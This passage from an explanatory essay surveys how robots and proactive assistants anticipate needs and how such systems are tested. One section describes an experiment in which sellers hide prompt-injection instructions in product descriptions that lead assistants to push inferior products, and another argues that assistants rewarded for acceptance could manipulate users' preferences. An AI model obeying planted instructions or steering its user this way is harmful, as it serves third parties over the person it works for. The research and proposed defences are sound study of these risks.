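For example, if a man in a wheelchair can reach any one of four objects on a table, his empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a robot slides a tray closer so that he can reach eight, his empowerment rises to 3 bits. The robot doesn't need to know which object he wants, so it doesn't need a list of possible goals, which might omit the right one. He also makes the choice himself, which answers much of the moral objection.

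Du and colleagues compared this approach with help based on goal inference, and described situations in which it avoids failures caused by ambiguous or wrongly specified goals. Calculating empowerment exactly is too slow for a robot that must learn and react in real time, so they used a faster approximation. In a user study, their method helped people perform a difficult simulated task by remote control.

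*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops the idea further. Its theoretical analysis considers a noisily rational person who might be pursuing any of a range of tasks, and a robot that can't observe which one. It aims to relate the person's control over future events to how well they can do at those tasks. This connection matters because more options aren't valuable in themselves. For example, a robot that puts a vase within reach of someone's elbow adds a possible outcome, because the person can now knock it over.

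Empowerment is also a poor measure of which options matter. A thirsty man may gain more from a glass of water than from being able to reach eight objects that aren't drinks. If he has asked for water, or the robot is nearly certain that he wants it, the robot should bring it. Widening his options makes most sense when the robot has little idea what he wants, or when a wrong guess would be hard to undo. The robot arm that moves straight ahead until it can tell whether the user wants the canteen or the cup also keeps both options within reach.

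Bystanders can also lose out. Suppose the man shares a kitchen, and the robot moves everything from the high shelves down to the worktop, where he can reach it. This doubles the number of things he can reach, a gain of 1 bit. If the clutter leaves his housemate with room for only two of the eight jobs she used to do there, she loses 2 bits. A robot that measures only its user's empowerment would count this as an improvement.

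Adding up everyone's empowerment would help, but in the kitchen it might lead the robot to leave everything on shelves the man can't reach. Inferring only its user's wishes would not solve the problem either, since acting on them may also disadvantage the housemate. Before rearranging a shared room, the robot should ask both of them.

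## Digital assistants that act before they are asked

Proactive digital assistants offer or carry out help without an explicit request. A household robot rarely needs to ask permission to rearrange a room, but a digital assistant could find something to offer every time its user opens an email, so even polite questions can become a nuisance. Proactive assistants therefore have to decide when to ask as well as when to act. Microsoft faced this problem in the 1990s, and companies that build assistants on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, face it now.

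### The Office Assistant and LookOut

The Office Assistant was an animated character, most famously a paperclip, that offered tips in Microsoft Office starting in 1997. It grew out of a research project that began in 1993. In *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz describes prototypes that used Bayesian models to estimate what a user needed from her recent actions, the state of the program and any question she had typed. The prototypes also estimated how likely she was to welcome an interruption, and offered help only when that probability passed a threshold, which she could adjust with a slider from "bother me less" to "bother me more". If she ignored an offer, it disappeared with a short apology.

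Microsoft released only part of this design. In Office 97, the Bayesian models helped interpret questions that users asked, while fairly simple rules determined when the paperclip popped up with a tip. Horvitz writes that the researchers had worried that these rule-based tips would distract people. The paperclip drew widespread scorn, and Microsoft's product managers eventually decided to remove it.

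This account comes from a researcher whose design Microsoft did not fully adopt, and the public never tried the full design. Better forecasts might have made the character less annoying, but losing the slider probably mattered more, because it would have helped even if the forecasts were poor.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) presented LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or filled in an appointment for her to check. The researchers had first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it continued to learn from what she did.

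LookOut chose whichever option had the highest expected value. Suppose that filling in an appointment is worth 10 to a user who wants one, and costs her 30 if she doesn't. Asking first is worth only 7 if she wants help, because she has to answer, and costs her 2 if she doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that she wants help, then

- acting is worth 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30
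- asking is worth 7p − 2(1 − p) = 9p − 2.

LookOut should do nothing when p is below 2/9 (about 22%), ask when p is between 2/9 and 28/31 (about 90%), and act when p is higher. If it could not ask, it should act whenever p is above 75%. At 80%, for example, acting is worth 2 on average, but asking is worth 5.2.

These numbers are invented, and the right ones depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, and less of a problem on a large screen, where it covers less of her work. If she is in a hurry, she loses more when the program fails to help. LookOut let users set these values or choose the two thresholds directly.

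LookOut also limited the harm of wrong guesses. If a message didn't give a definite time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user pick the day. It delayed its offers until the user had probably finished reading, because data from several users showed that they spent longer on longer messages before turning to the calendar. Horvitz explains how to choose between acting and asking, but does not report how often LookOut guessed right or whether it saved anyone time.

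### Control or delegation

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) is a debate about whether software should take the initiative. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argued for direct manipulation, in which people see their options on screen, choose by pointing and can reverse each step. One of his examples displayed 1,500 films as dots, which viewers could narrow down with sliders. Another plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders, and some odd lines on the chart turned out to be groups brought in on the same day on the same drugs charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns a person might notice at a glance.

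Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. People who can predict and control what their software does can answer for the results, and he thought that agents would undermine this. He gave the example of his own autofocus camera, which someone borrowed to photograph one of the debates. Nearly all the pictures were useless because the camera had focused on a poster in the background. Shneiderman suggested that the photographer, the manufacturer and he himself might each be partly to blame.

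Pattie Maes, who led a research group on software agents at MIT, replied that people would have to delegate. She said that computers now connected them to a constantly changing network, that most users were no longer experts, and that they had more to keep track of than they could manage alone. She said she would not fix her own car even if it had a perfect interface for the job, and didn't mind leaving the details to a mechanic. But she agreed that users must understand what an agent does and never feel out of control.

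Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents still need a good interface that users can work with directly. Shneiderman accepted that software could adapt out of sight, as a car engine does, provided users could still predict what it would do. Maes thought they disagreed partly because Shneiderman designed for professionals with well-organised data, while she designed for untrained people on the web.

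One of her group's agents, which sold second-hand goods in an online marketplace, let people delegate without giving up much control. The owner of a CD could tell it to start at $12, go no lower than $9 and take up to two months. The agent would then negotiate by itself, but the owner had chosen the goal and the limits. If an assistant decided by itself to sell the CD, Shneiderman's question about who is responsible would be much harder to answer.

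### What current assistants do unasked

ChatGPT Pulse does research for people without waiting for a question. OpenAI released it as a preview on 25 September 2025, first to mobile users on its Pro plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), it bases its updates on a user's chats, feedback and connected apps. eWeek's *ChatGPT Can Now Deliver Custom Daily Updates* explains that it works overnight and presents the results each morning as a set of cards. A card might suggest a meal or the next workout in a training plan.

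According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, Pulse's access to Gmail and Google Calendar is off by default. Once a user opts in, ChatGPT can read both in the background without a new request each time. It might then suggest restaurants for an upcoming trip. Users can tell it what to research, rate the results and delete their past feedback.

The assistant only shows cards, so a low threshold for acting is reasonable. If a useful card saves two minutes and a useless one takes five seconds to dismiss, a card is worth showing when it is more than 4% likely to be useful. An assistant that booked restaurants would need a much higher threshold.

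OpenAI intends to go further. eWeek quotes its aim of building systems that take helpful actions for people "based on your direction". This could mean that the user approves each booking, or that she gave a general instruction months ago. She should approve each action that spends money or makes a commitment, unless she has set limits as clear as those for selling the CD.

Some agents already have more freedom. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) notes that open-source software such as OpenClaw lets anyone run a personal agent on their own device. The paper distinguishes three levels of initiative: an agent can prepare material in the background, suggest something for the user to review, or carry out a task without further confirmation. A programmer might let an agent edit a program's tests without asking, but insist on reviewing any change to the program itself.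 OpenAI describes Pulse as preparing material and making suggestions. Oh and colleagues say that most agents in use still wait for a request, so there is little experience yet of how people live with agents that act without confirmation.

### How people react to unrequested help

Phones can also offer help unasked. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite Google's Magic Cue for Pixel phones as an example and describe their own assistant, which runs on smart glasses. ProAgent uses sound, movement and location to decide when to take more pictures with the glasses' camera. An AI model then judges from the images and other data whether the wearer needs help. When the wearer approaches a bus stop, for instance, ProAgent might show when the next bus will arrive.

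Twenty volunteers recorded 92 hours of their daily lives in five cities. The researchers later asked them to rate help that ProAgent had generated from recordings like these. Fifteen of the 20 said the help was not intrusive, and the other five were neutral. Fifteen found it useful, and 17 said they would be willing to use such a system every day.

Nobody called the help intrusive, but with only 20 participants, the true share who would could be as high as about 14%. The ratings were probably also more favourable because participants judged the help afterwards, when it could no longer interrupt a conversation or distract them on a busy street. The ratings suggest that the help suited the situation, but not that participants would tolerate it all day.

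Their comments also suggest that being asked can be a burden. Several disliked other systems in the study that asked whether they needed help, and preferred to see the arrival time or the discount straight away. Reading "Would you like the bus times?" takes about as much attention as reading the times. If the help is only information, an assistant should usually show it or stay silent, and save its questions for actions that have consequences.

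Participants also differed in what they considered helpful. Some wanted price comparisons for expensive products but not for everyday goods, while others thought the comparisons felt like advertising. ProAgent can learn from complaints, for example that someone doesn't want bus times at a stop she is only walking past. It also has a filter that holds back repeated or badly timed reminders. When Yang and colleagues removed the filter, the number of reminders nearly doubled, but the system's overall score for recognising when people needed help hardly changed. Nearly half of the unfiltered reminders therefore seem to have been unnecessary.

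Oh and colleagues asked 30 people to respond to scenarios involving a proactive agent. Participants often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted help while they were away, even when they had to correct the result. Their trust fell sharply after a single instance of the agent going further than they wanted, even though it had done the task correctly. Trust did not always recover when the agent went back to respecting their wishes.

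These were reactions to scenarios, and people with a real deadline might be more forgiving. But checking an agent's work after losing trust in it can take up much of the time it saves. Suppose an agent saves its user one minute on each routine email it answers. If it oversteps once and she starts spending 30 seconds checking every reply, she loses half of that saving until she trusts it again.

### When help becomes presumptuous

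When help seems presumptuous, it is often because it comes at a bad time or because the user cannot undo it. The LookOut example shows how both affect the thresholds. In each row below, wanted help is still worth 10 if the assistant acts and 7 if it asks first.

| Situation | Loss from an unwanted action | Loss from an unwanted question | Ask above | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 2 | 22% | 90% |
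| User is deep in other work | 60 | 8 | 53% | 95% |
| User can easily undo the action | 5 | 2 | 22% | 50% |
| User cannot undo the action | 300 | 2 | 22% | 99% |

An undo button therefore justifies much more initiative. Without one, the assistant would need forecasts that are reliable at 99%, and few guesses about what someone wants to do with an email are likely to be that good, so it should nearly always ask first. If the user is busy, it can also wait, an option the table leaves out. A suggestion about next week's meeting is just as useful an hour later.

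Speaking for the user is hard to undo. If an assistant accepts a dinner invitation in her name, the host may turn someone else away. If she then cancels, she breaks a promise that the assistant made for her. Drafting the acceptance and leaving her to send it saves most of the typing and keeps the decision with her. Even a correct guess about what she wants does not replace her decision, as with the robot that brought tea to a woman who had ordered coffee.

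An assistant can cause harm by revealing private information even when its forecast is right. Suppose it reads a message from a clinic and correctly infers that its user will need a taxi to her appointment. If it displays an offer to book one while she is sharing her screen at work, her colleagues learn about the appointment. Requiring the assistant to be more certain before it acts would not prevent this. It would need a separate rule about where it may show anything it learned from private messages.

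These assistants also affect other people's privacy. An inbox contains messages from people who never agreed to let an assistant read them, and smart glasses film whoever is nearby. Yang and colleagues say that ProAgent can run on personal devices without sending data to the cloud, and could use lights or sounds to tell bystanders when it is recording. Keeping the data local is a real protection, but a warning is a weaker one because a bystander who objects can do little except move away.

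### How a seller can steer someone else's assistant

An assistant that reads widely also reads text written by sellers. In an indirect prompt injection, someone puts instructions in a web page, message or other text, hoping that an AI agent will read and follow them. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a seller adds such instructions to its product description.

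The seller in this experiment knows nothing about the user and cannot see her data, but the assistant can. The seller gives the assistant general instructions to concentrate on the product, relate it to what the assistant knows about the user, and offer her further help with it. The assistant then produces a personal sales pitch that the seller could not have written.

The researchers created 144 test cases from 24 kinds of decision. In each case the assistant could recommend one of three products, and a second AI model played the user and decided whether to accept the recommendation. The promoted product always met the user's basic requirements, but in a third of the cases it was worse than its rivals. In one of these cases, the promoted grocery membership cost $105.60 a year and had no saved shopping lists, while its two rivals cost $92.16 and $96.00 and included them.

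The cases ran in three simulated environments, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the assistant and six models as users. The table shows how often users chose the promoted product.

| How the assistant works | All products, no instructions | All products, with instructions | Worse products, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the user's notes | 9.5% | 86.9% | 50% to 90% |
| Uses a separate program to decide when to offer help | 15.9% | 62.8% | 13% to 58% |
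| Retrieves memories of earlier interactions | 27.0% | 60.6% | 17% to 29% |

The first two columns of percentages are averages, and the last gives the range across the six simulated users. Without the seller's instructions, none of them chose the promoted product when it was worse. The instructions also increased acceptance with each of the five other assistant models that Wang and colleagues tried, though by less on average.

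Relating the product to the user's circumstances seems to have made the assistant much more persuasive. In the first environment, where GPT-5 played both assistant and user, simulated users accepted in 44% of cases when the assistant was told only to promote the product. Acceptance rose to 80% when the assistant was also told to make this personal connection, and to 88% when it was told to offer further help as well. Promotion and offers of help without the personal connection led to acceptance in only 34% of cases. In a separate test, however, the simulated users rejected every proposal that got their required settings wrong.

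A seller can therefore change what an assistant infers its user needs. In the first environment, the assistant recommended the promoted product in 43% of cases without the instructions and in nearly 100% with them. Once the assistant recommends a product regardless of quality, its recommendation carries no information about quality, but the user can't easily tell.

Longer conversations gave users more chance to resist. In 25 further tasks, an organisation wanted something that the user had good reasons to refuse, such as permission to use a private thank-you message in its marketing. With GPT-5 playing both user and assistant, hidden instructions raised the share of conversations in which the assistant supported the organisation's goal from 32% to 92%. The number of users who fully agreed rose from two to six. With four other pairs of models, that number rose by three at most, and in one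 pair it fell by one. When one user refused to share her thank-you message, the assistant asked her to reconsider if the company used only her first name and a job description. She refused again, and the assistant helped her to decline.

All the users were simulated, so these rates do not show how often real people would give in. Real people might read less carefully than an AI model, or be more suspicious of a sales pitch. The researchers also did not test any defences, so the study provides little evidence of how often such instructions would get past an assistant that had them.

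Even so, the results are a warning about relying on the user's approval as a safeguard, because these users did approve. Asking for approval works well when the user can recognise a bad action, such as a payment to a stranger, but less well when the assistant has written an accurate and personal argument for an inferior choice and said little about the alternatives. A human check also failed when the remote worker told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

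A seller may describe its product but has no right to direct someone else's assistant, and better protection would start from that principle. A separate program could extract facts such as price and features from each description and pass only those to the assistant that holds the user's information. Developers could compare the recommendation with and without the seller's wording, and warn the user if it changes. Showing her the rival products would also let her see the cheaper grocery membership for herself. None of these defences is complete, because a seller could still leave out a drawback or disguise an instruction as a fact.

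### Assistants rewarded for acceptance

An assistant might also steer its user without outside interference, because of how its developers measure success. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) aims to maximise how often users accept an assistant's proposals. People marked proposed tasks as acceptable or not, and the researchers trained a model to imitate their judgements. Staying silent counts as a success when the user needs nothing, which sensibly discourages pestering. But a user's acceptance doesn't show how much the help was worth to her.

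Suppose an assistant can offer to order a takeaway, which its user accepts 90% of the time, or to plan a meal for her to cook, which she accepts 50% of the time. If the takeaway is worth 1 to her and the home-cooked meal 4, the takeaway offer is worth 0.9 on average and the meal-planning offer 2. An assistant rewarded for acceptance would still offer the takeaway. After a few months, she might have got out of the habit of cooking and accept 95% of the takeaway offers. The assistant's forecasts would then look more accurate because it had changed her habits, even though it had learned nothing new about what is good for her.

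Some evidence supports parts of this argument. Wang and colleagues cite research in which an opinionated writing assistant shifted the views people expressed, and assistants instructed to promote products influenced what people chose. An assistant rewarded when its user accepts its help could succeed most easily by changing what the user wants, just as Sadigh and colleagues' simulated car cut in front of drivers to make progress.

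Lu and colleagues do not report that their assistant changed anyone's preferences. Its training scored each proposal separately, which gave it little incentive to do so. The risk of changing preferences is greater for an assistant that learns from the same person for months and is rewarded for everything that person later accepts.

Developers could reduce that risk by asking people at the end of each month which suggestions they were glad of. They could also have the assistant make no suggestions on randomly chosen evenings. If the user cooks much more often on those evenings, the takeaway offers are influencing what she eats, and the assistant should not count the offers she accepts as proof that it correctly predicted what she wanted.

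## How anticipatory behaviour can be tested before release

Withholding an assistant's suggestions on randomly chosen evenings can show whether it is changing its user's habits, but only after she has started using it. Developers have to find the more dangerous faults before release. They can check an agent's forecasts against recordings of what people did, which takes few resources but doesn't show how people react to the agent. They can also let it act among real or simulated people and count how often it acts when it should have done nothing.

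### Comparing forecasts with recordings

Researchers usually score trajectory predictions by displacement error, the distance between where the software predicted someone would be and where they actually were. The average displacement error is the mean over the whole path, and the final displacement error is the error at the last predicted moment. If a predictor is off by 0.5, 1 and 3 metres at three successive moments, its average error is 1.5 metres and its final error is 3 metres.

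In *Agent Behaviour Prediction for Urban Autonomous Driving*, Zabolotnii tested pedestrian predictors on recordings from a self-driving car in Tartu, Estonia. One neural network's average error fell from 1.72 to 0.83 metres when it produced ten paths instead of one, because only the best path counted. But the planner has no way to identify the right path among the ten, and Zabolotnii notes that extra paths can make planning harder. When every predictor produced only one path, a simpler method that used the pedestrian's gaze and a map had an error of 0.97 metres, lower than all three networks in the comparison.

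An average can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians are beside a road and 10 of them step into it.

| Predictor | Average error, 990 who stay | Average error, 10 who step out | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 m | 3.0 m | 0.23 m |
| B | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 0.30 m |

Predictor A has the lower average error, but it is off by almost the width of a lane for the ten people who step out, and those are the people the car might hit. A tester should therefore report errors for people who step out separately.

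Yes-or-no forecasts have a similar problem. Precision is the share of warnings that are right, and recall is the share of real events that the software catches. F1 combines the two with equal weight. The next table uses the same 1,000 pedestrians and the earlier braking example's assumption that a missed crossing is 500 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Predictor | Warnings (correct) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
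|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 | 99.0% | – | 0% | 0 | 5,000 |
| Selective | 6 (5) | 99.4% | 83% | 50% | 0.63 | 2,501 |
| Cautious | 50 (9) | 95.8% | 18% | 90% | 0.30 | 541 |

The cautious predictor has the lowest accuracy and less than half the F1 of the selective predictor, yet it is by far the best for deciding when to brake. If a false alarm did as much harm as a miss, the selective predictor would be better, because it makes 6 errors and the cautious one makes 42. So a tester needs to know what the agent will do with the forecast before choosing between them.

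A correct forecast also has to come early enough. *HINT-Bench* (Bo, Garrell Zulueta and Sanfeliu, 2025) is a set of tests for service robots that measures the average time to a correct prediction and how noisy sensor data affect the forecasts. The software has to recognise whether a simulated person is behaving cooperatively, neutrally or adversarially, from snapshots taken at distances of 1 to 5 metres or times of 1 to 9 seconds.

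For a car at 50 km/h, recognising a pedestrian's intention half a second sooner leaves another 7 metres for stopping. But an early right answer may be luck. If a predictor's output changes from "cross" to "wait" and back to "cross", and the pedestrian crosses, the first output was right, but the planner couldn't rely on the predictor until the third. It seems better to measure how long the software takes to settle on the right answer.

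Calibration needs a separate check at the probabilities where the planner changes its action. In the earlier example, the braking threshold was 0.2%. If a perfectly calibrated predictor made 10,000 independent forecasts of 0.2%, the expected number of events would be 20, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 12 to 29.

### Closed-loop tests

A recording stays the same whatever the tested car does, so a replay can make the car look worse or better than it is. Suppose a human driver slowed down and a pedestrian crossed. If the tested car keeps its speed, the recorded pedestrian walks into its path, though a real one would probably have waited. If the car keeps creeping forward and stopping at a crosswalk, the recorded pedestrians walk on calmly, though real ones might hesitate halfway.

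In a closed-loop test, each of the agent's actions changes what it observes next, so errors can build up, as *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) points out. The paper also cites evidence that a planner's displacement score on recordings depends largely on information about the car's own motion. A planner could therefore score fairly well by continuing the car's current motion while barely responding to anyone else.

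In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a predictor's accuracy on recordings indicates how well a car using it will drive. They combined eight predictors with two planners in a simulator where other road users reacted to the car, and ran 50 scenarios per predictor in each experiment. They scored driving on safety, speed and smoothness combined. A predictor's average error on recordings did not significantly predict this score. With the more sophisticated planner, larger errors tended to go with better driving, but that trend was not reliable.

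When the researchers measured the errors during the simulated drives instead, smaller errors went with better driving. They attribute 77% of the original mismatch to this change with the simple planner and 70% with the other. Their figures imply that the correlation moved from about 0 to −0.77 with the simple planner and from about +0.65 to −0.5 with the other, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. Eight predictors are too few to make these numbers precise, but the direction is plausible because a forecast changes how the car moves, which changes what people do next.

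Computing time also affected how well the car drove. When it had to plan in real time, it drove best with a rule that assumes everyone will keep their current speed and direction, which takes a thousandth of a second to apply. One of the slower predictors took 0.22 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 3 metres. Several of the neural networks performed about as well as the simple rule when the car had 30 times as long to plan.

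Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, also found that the predictor that scored best on recordings did not produce the best driving. They tested a planner that considers only the most likely path and a contingency planner in 50 difficult scenes, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. The table shows some of their results. Wayformer and MTR are neural networks, and MTR-Mini is a version of MTR with 86% fewer parameters.

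| Forecasts | Average error on recordings | Collisions, single-path planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 14% | 6% |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 16% | 2% |

MTR-Mini ranked fifth on recordings, but with the contingency planner it gave the best overall driving score of any real predictor. Each scene counts for 2%, so MTR-Mini's advantage over MTR amounts to three collisions. The planner seems to have mattered more. Contingency planning reduced collisions with every predictor, and the single-path planner had six collisions even with perfect forecasts.

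The other road users in these scenes followed their recorded paths, so they couldn't brake for the car or make way for it. Some of the collisions might not have happened if they could have reacted. The scenes did show that forecasts get worse in difficult situations, where they matter most. Wayformer's average error was 0.87 metres in these scenes, compared with 0.57 metres across the wider collection of recordings they came from.

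Some newer offline scores are more informative. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight driving systems and finds a correlation of 0.90 between an overall offline score and performance in a closed-loop test. The offline and closed-loop rankings still differed, partly because very cautious systems did well offline but lost points in the closed-loop test for driving too slowly. The collision part of the offline score had a correlation of only 0.45. With eight systems, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9, so a good offline collision score is weak evidence that a car will avoid collisions.

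Closed-loop tests depend on how realistic the simulated people are. If they always make way, a car that drives aggressively will look safe. Developers should therefore include people who never yield, people who freeze and people who haven't noticed the car. Reactive tests are also harder to replicate. When Zabolotnii tried to make the Tartu tests fully reactive, the results varied too much between runs to replicate easily. Because one run without a failure may be luck, a tester has to run each scene many times and report how often the car failed.

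### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a predictor's past errors into a safety margin with a stated success rate. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, explain how a robot can use it. The developer sets aside recordings that the predictor did not train on, measures its error on each and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. With k recordings and an acceptable failure rate δ, the margin is the error at position

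(k + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up.

With 99 recordings and a failure rate of 5%, the safety margin is the 95th smallest prediction error. If that error is 0.8 metres, the planner keeps out of a circle with that radius around the person's predicted position. A less accurate predictor produces a larger circle, but the next person will still be inside it with a probability of at least 95%.

Lower failure rates require more data. For a rate of 0.2%, the formula gives no finite margin with fewer than 499 recordings, and with exactly 499 the margin is the largest recorded error. Covering a whole path is harder because every moment adds a chance of failure. Lindemann and colleagues divide the failure rate among the moments, so a 5% rate over 20 moments leaves 0.25% for each. The circles for later moments can then become so large that the robot freezes, so they have it plan again at every step.

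The 95% is also an average over everyone. If a tenth of the people are children, circles that contain every adult but only half of the children still meet the 95% guarantee. A car that drives past schools would need a separate margin for children.

The guarantee depends on new encounters being like the recorded ones. Lindemann and colleagues say they assume that the robot's actions don't change how people move, which they consider roughly true for a cautious car. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can fail. Suppose the recordings show pedestrians near a slow car, and 95% of them stay within 0.8 metres of their predicted positions. That small margin allows the car to drive faster and pass closer. Some pedestrians then jump back or start to run, so fewer than 95% stay within 0.8 metres.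 New recordings would give a new margin, but using it would again change how the car drives and how people react.

Their solution is to start with a margin that is certainly large enough, such as 2 metres, and update it in rounds. After each round of driving, the developer calculates

new margin = error from the latest recordings + s × largest change in the car's commands,

where s limits how far people's paths can shift in response to the car. If the latest error is 0.8 metres, people shift by at most 0.5 metres for each 1 metre per second squared of extra acceleration, and the new plan adds at most 0.6, the margin is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 metres.

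Finding a value for s that holds is difficult. An undecided pedestrian may cross if the car slows slightly and wait if it doesn't, so a tiny change in the car's speed could put her several metres from where she would otherwise have been. The researchers tested the method on a simulated car and pedestrian and on a drone, and these tests don't show how real pedestrians would behave.

Other methods also recalculate the margin as behaviour changes. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) uses simulated reactions to the robot's latest plan, so the result depends on the simulation. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) reports success rates up to 9.6% better than those of other conformal methods in simulations with two or three agents. The problem remains in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026). Its theory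 allows for people who react to the robot, but its model was trained on recordings of pedestrians with no robot present. A developer who uses any of these margins should count how often people leave the circle in closed-loop tests.

### Tests for needless braking

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS No. 127, tests for both missed hazards and false alarms, because a car that brakes for everything would pass a test in which people always step into the road. NHTSA issued the standard in 2024 and gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. The main US carmakers' association argued that current technology could not meet the requirements, and challenged the standard in court in January 2025.

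In the pedestrian tests, the car must avoid touching a dummy that crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it. In one test, which resembles the Santa Monica crash, a child-sized dummy comes out from behind parked cars as the test car approaches at up to 50 km/h (31 mph). In the false-activation tests, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, or between two parked cars. It fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration.

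These tests are a useful minimum, but they reveal little about forecasts of intention. Neither false-activation test includes a pedestrian who walks up to the kerb and stops. The tests are also unlikely to detect rare faults. A car that brakes needlessly for one in every 1,000 pairs of parked cars would pass a single run 99.9% of the time, but would still brake needlessly on city streets regularly. Regulators would also need the number of needless hard stops per million miles of ordinary driving.

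UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, requires that the system cause no reasonably foreseeable collision that a competent, careful human driver could prevent. It also requires the car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, drafted for adoption in 2026, relies less on fixed manoeuvres. It calls for a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, tests, and reports on how the cars perform in use.

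A safety case suits forecasting software better than a short list of known manoeuvres, because a developer can tune a car to pass the list. But a safety case can also leave out situations its author didn't think of, so regulators should choose some of the test scenes themselves and keep them secret until the test.

### Tests for assistants

Assistants need a similar balance, but most of the available tests measure only one side of it and leave out needless interruptions. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does measure them. It uses recordings of more than 500 hours of people's computer use, with notes of when those people turned to an AI tool. The assistant being tested sees what a user was doing beforehand and has to decide whether she needs help and, if so, what kind.

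Models offered help far too often. Without extra training, the most accurate, DeepSeek-V3.2, decided correctly whether to offer help 64.4% of the time. It offered help at 81% of the moments when people sought it, but only 61% of its offers came at such moments. Several other models offered help at more than 90% of these moments, but only 50% to 56% of their offers were well timed. These were older models. Training on 741 examples from real recordings raised a small Llama model's score from 57% to 74%, while the same number of synthetic examples raised it to 62%.

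Even the 61% figure is inflated, because people sought help at about half of the test moments. DeepSeek's results imply that it also offered help at about 52% of the other moments. If people wanted help at only 5% of moments, about one offer in 13 would be welcome. The real share might be higher, because the researchers chose other moments that were hard to distinguish from those when people sought help. People may also welcome some help they wouldn't have sought.

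*π-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants can work out what users leave unsaid. It has 100 tasks for five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each task starts with a vague request and has a list of unstated needs, such as a preferred file format from an earlier session. The proactivity score is

(needs met without being told + needs the assistant asked about) / all unstated needs.

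In May 2026 GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score, 67.0%, and no other model tested passed 66%. A separate score measures how much of the finished task is right. Kimi K2.5 got 61.6% on that but only 43.1% on proactivity, because it often waited for the user to spell out what she wanted. On tasks that built on earlier sessions, GPT-5.4's proactivity score fell from 78.5% to 64.9% when the researchers removed those sessions.

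The proactivity formula has no penalty for doing things the user didn't want. An assistant that meets four of her five needs but also reorganises her files unasked would score 80%, while one that meets three and leaves everything else alone would score 60%. The formula also gives equal credit for acting and asking, which is reasonable when choosing a file format but not when sending an email in her name.

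*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chatbot adds something useful that the user has implied but not requested. In one example, a user has finished planning an event installation and mentions loading the car. A good reply suggests packing in reverse order, so that the items needed first come out first. A generic offer of further help always fails. The test has 198 dialogues with 624 scored replies.

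Chatbots did worst at this once the user's task was complete. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, passing 37.2% of those cases, and 14 of the 16 models passed fewer than 20%. People seem to like such additions. When a model was given the scoring criteria, people preferred the resulting replies to its ordinary ones in 80% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But the test scores only moments when an addition is due, so it wouldn't penalise a chatbot for adding advice to every message. This gap matters less for a chatbot, whose unwanted advice is easy to ignore, than for an assistant that can spend money.

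Proactivity-Gym, from Oh and colleagues, comes closest to a suitable release test. It simulates seven to ten days in a user's life, and what the agent does on one day affects the next. Some opportunities to act have already passed or resolved themselves, and in those cases the agent should do nothing. The scores cover the quality of the agent's work, whether it puts urgent work first, and whether it does as much without approval as the user wants.

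Newer models did well on quality but badly on restraint. Claude Opus 5 scored 65.1 out of 100 for quality, but handled timing correctly in only 51.7% of cases and went as far as the user wanted in 52.4%. Every other model scored below 20% on timing. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol reason for longer raised its quality score from 50.0 to 58.9 but did not make it much better at respecting the user's limits.

| Test | What it scores | Does unwanted action lower the score? | Best result |
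|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgentBench | When to help, and how | Yes | 64.4% correct on when to help, without extra training |
| π-Bench | Unstated needs met or asked about | No | 67.0% |
| ProactBench | Useful additions to a reply | No | 37.2% once the task is complete |
| Proactivity-Gym | Quality, timing and respect for limits | Yes | 65.1 for quality, 51.7% on timing, 52.4% on limits |

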